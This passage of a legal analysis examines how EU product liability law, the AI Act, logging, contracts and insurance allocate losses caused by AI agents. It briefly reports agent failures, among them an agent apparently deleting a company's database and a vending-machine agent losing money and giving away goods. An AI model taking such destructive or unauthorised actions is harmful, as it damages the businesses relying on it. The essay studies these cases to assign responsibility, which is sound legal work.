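The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with joint liability for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A victim must prove a defect, some damage and a link between them, but not carelessness.

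Under the directive, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product or sells it under their own name. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. If a company builds a defective component into its product, the victim can claim from both that company and the component's maker. So if a defective model made Cursor's agent unsafe, a victim could probably claim from both Cursor and Anthropic. Anthropic could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of Cursor's product or in Cursor's instructions to Anthropic.

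Railway's position is less clear. An online service that a product needs for one of its functions can count as a component, but only if the product's manufacturer supplied the connection or agreed to it. Making the connection technically possible isn't enough, so a cloud host that a customer chose and connected probably isn't a component of Cursor's agent. The host's own software might still count as a separate product.

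Most deployers aren't manufacturers, though a company that builds an agent for its own use can be one. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes mistakes by people who aren't concentrating. This could help the victim of an agent whose only safeguard was an approval prompt that most users accept without reading. Warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

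A court has to presume that a product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise, if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to hand over;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include a rule that it must keep logs;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use; or
- the victim shows that a defect is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove one, for example because of the technology's complexity.

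The fourth presumption matters most for AI, because the victim doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

The directive's main weakness is how few losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. PocketOS couldn't claim for its database, and the rental businesses couldn't claim for their bookings. A customer who paid extra for another car couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If an agent erased someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them, but not if they could restore them for free from a backup. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to increase the number of claims, but few are likely to involve the kind of mistake agents make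 at work.

For the losses it does cover, the directive lets victims recover in full from any liable company, which can then claim from the others. A third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes, so a stranger injured by a defective agent could recover everything from its manufacturer, even if the deployer had given the agent far too much access. The victim's own negligence can reduce the claim, however.

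Many countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of member states had published drafts as of June. Austria's justice ministry published its draft on 23 October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that the public consultation ended on 12 November with no government bill yet in parliament. Victims generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into law, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

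### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is mainly about preventing harm and leaves compensation to other laws. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the Act divides duties among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. For the PocketOS agent, these would be Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS. A tool provider like Railway fits none of the three roles.

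Providers of the most capable models must identify and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, and calls for testing models with the tools an agent might use. A system provider that builds on such a model relies on the model provider for information about the model's behaviour and limits. If the system is high-risk, its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and make it suitably accurate and robust. The deployer uses the system under its own authority and knows the most about the task.

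Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between these companies. The model provider knows the model best but can't foresee every risk that arises when someone connects it to particular tools in a particular workplace. In one experiment they mention, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Testing by the model provider therefore can't replace checks by the companies further down the chain, but those companies usually have less expertise and money.

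An EU amendment to the Act in June 2026 partly addresses this problem. If a company changes the purpose of someone else's system so that the system becomes high-risk, that company becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider has to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. But it can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

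Many agents may fall outside the stricter rules because the Act defines high risk mainly by intended use. The category covers safety components of certain regulated products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent doesn't fall into the category just because it could do costly damage, such as deleting a company's database. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's other material suggested such uses.

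The June amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay could affect compensation, since a victim can't argue that a product broke a mandatory safety rule until that rule applies.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Businesses with claims like PocketOS's therefore have to rely on their contracts and each country's ordinary liability law.

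### A parcel of insulin and two incomplete logs

Whatever rule a country chooses, a court needs evidence of what each company's agent did. Suppose a pharmacy uses an agent to book deliveries, and a parcel company uses an agent from another supplier to organise them. The pharmacy's agent sends a list of twelve parcels, the last of which contains insulin, then a message asking the parcel company to keep the last one cold. But the parcel company's agent has already sorted the list by postcode, so it refrigerates a box of vitamins instead. The insulin spends the day in a hot van, and the patient who injects it ends up in hospital.

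The pharmacy's log shows that its agent asked for the insulin to be kept cold in transit. The parcel company's log shows that its agent was told to cool the last parcel and did so. Each company can use its own log to blame the other. To find the mistake, someone has to match the message in both logs and compare the two lists of parcels.

Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, argues that legislators have mostly planned for a single agent with a known developer and deployer. Agents can now choose other companies' agents while they work, so no human may have picked the combination that caused the harm. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy, but doesn't settle how several companies should divide the loss. A court might treat the agents as components of one product, but that area of law assumes a manufacturer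 chose the components in advance, not that software chose them during the work.

Srinivasan proposes that each handover between agents leave a record of which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need an identifier that others can verify and trace to its developer. In the insulin case, the record would have to include the list each agent was using when it sent or read the message.

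The Agent2Agent protocol already sets out how agents from different companies exchange messages, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a standard way to record their actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. The paper proposes a register that links every agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time the agent acts.

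From that, the patient could learn whom to sue but not which parcel was last on each list. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that agents outside the register would remain a problem, and list testing the system in practice among the open questions.

If the parcel company deletes its logs after thirty days and the patient finds a lawyer after sixty, the evidence is gone. Public authorities may act faster, as state attorneys general did when they asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. (California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards, as Blycha and colleagues report.) An individual victim needs a law that already requires companies to keep logs for a minimum period.

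Europe's directive solves only part of this problem. A claimant with a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. But a defendant has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it kept no logs, the court presumes a defect only if some law required the product to be able to keep them. The directive also leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law, so if the patient sued only the supplier of the parcel company's agent, she might have to rely on national law to get the pharmacy's log.

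The choice between joint and proportionate liability affects who suffers when the records are incomplete. Under proportionate liability, the patient may have to prove how much of her injury each company caused. Under joint liability, she still has to establish that a company is liable, but she can then collect full damages from it and leave the companies to argue over their shares. The companies have access to the logs, and each has a reason to keep good ones in case it has to claim contribution from the others.

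Logs can also expose medical details and trade secrets, so putting every message in a shared database would be unwise. Each company could instead keep its own records and release only the matching entries after an accident. The directive already lets courts restrict access to trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies can also agree in advance who will bear a loss, and they may do this better than a court because they know their own systems. For example, a cloud host might indemnify a platform operator for accidents that the host's delay should have prevented, while the operator indemnifies the host for those caused by a wrong label. If a court later divides the damages differently, the companies can pay each other under the contract to restore the agreed split.

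Suppose the patient wins £200,000 and the court blames the pharmacy and the parcel company equally. She collects it all from the pharmacy, which would normally claim £100,000 from the parcel company. But their contract limits any claim between them to £5,000, so the pharmacy bears the other £195,000. If she had collected from the parcel company instead, it would have had to pay her the full £200,000, because she never agreed to the £5,000 limit. If the limit applied to her, any two companies could sign a contract saying that neither owed anything to the people they injured.

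The European directive expressly prevents contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. It does let a manufacturer agree not to claim against a small software company whose component it uses. Such an agreement can protect a start-up from ruinous claims by a large business partner, but an injured person can still sue the start-up.

Contracts are harder to rely on when agents find each other while they work, because their owners may never have dealt with each other. Companies could instead join a scheme with common rules, as banks and shops do when they accept a card network's rules on chargebacks. The operator of an agent marketplace could admit only companies that accept its rules on keeping logs and dividing losses. Those rules would not bind people outside the scheme, such as a patient who has never heard of the marketplace.

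Insurance spreads a loss among many policyholders. An insurer that pays the patient on behalf of the pharmacy can usually take over the pharmacy's claim against the parcel company, so it has a reason to insist on good records before selling a policy. An insurer that covers both companies has little to gain from a dispute over their shares of the loss and could require them to use the same parcel numbers.

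Insurers need to estimate the risk before they can cover it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. They use this to argue for their own register, but insurers would struggle to estimate the risk under any system that can't trace an accident to its cause.

An insurance policy, like a contract, can't limit the claim of someone who isn't a party to it. If the pharmacy's policy pays at most £50,000, or excludes accidents involving AI agents, the pharmacy still owes the patient £200,000. If she can't collect all of it from the pharmacy, joint liability lets her claim the rest from the parcel company.
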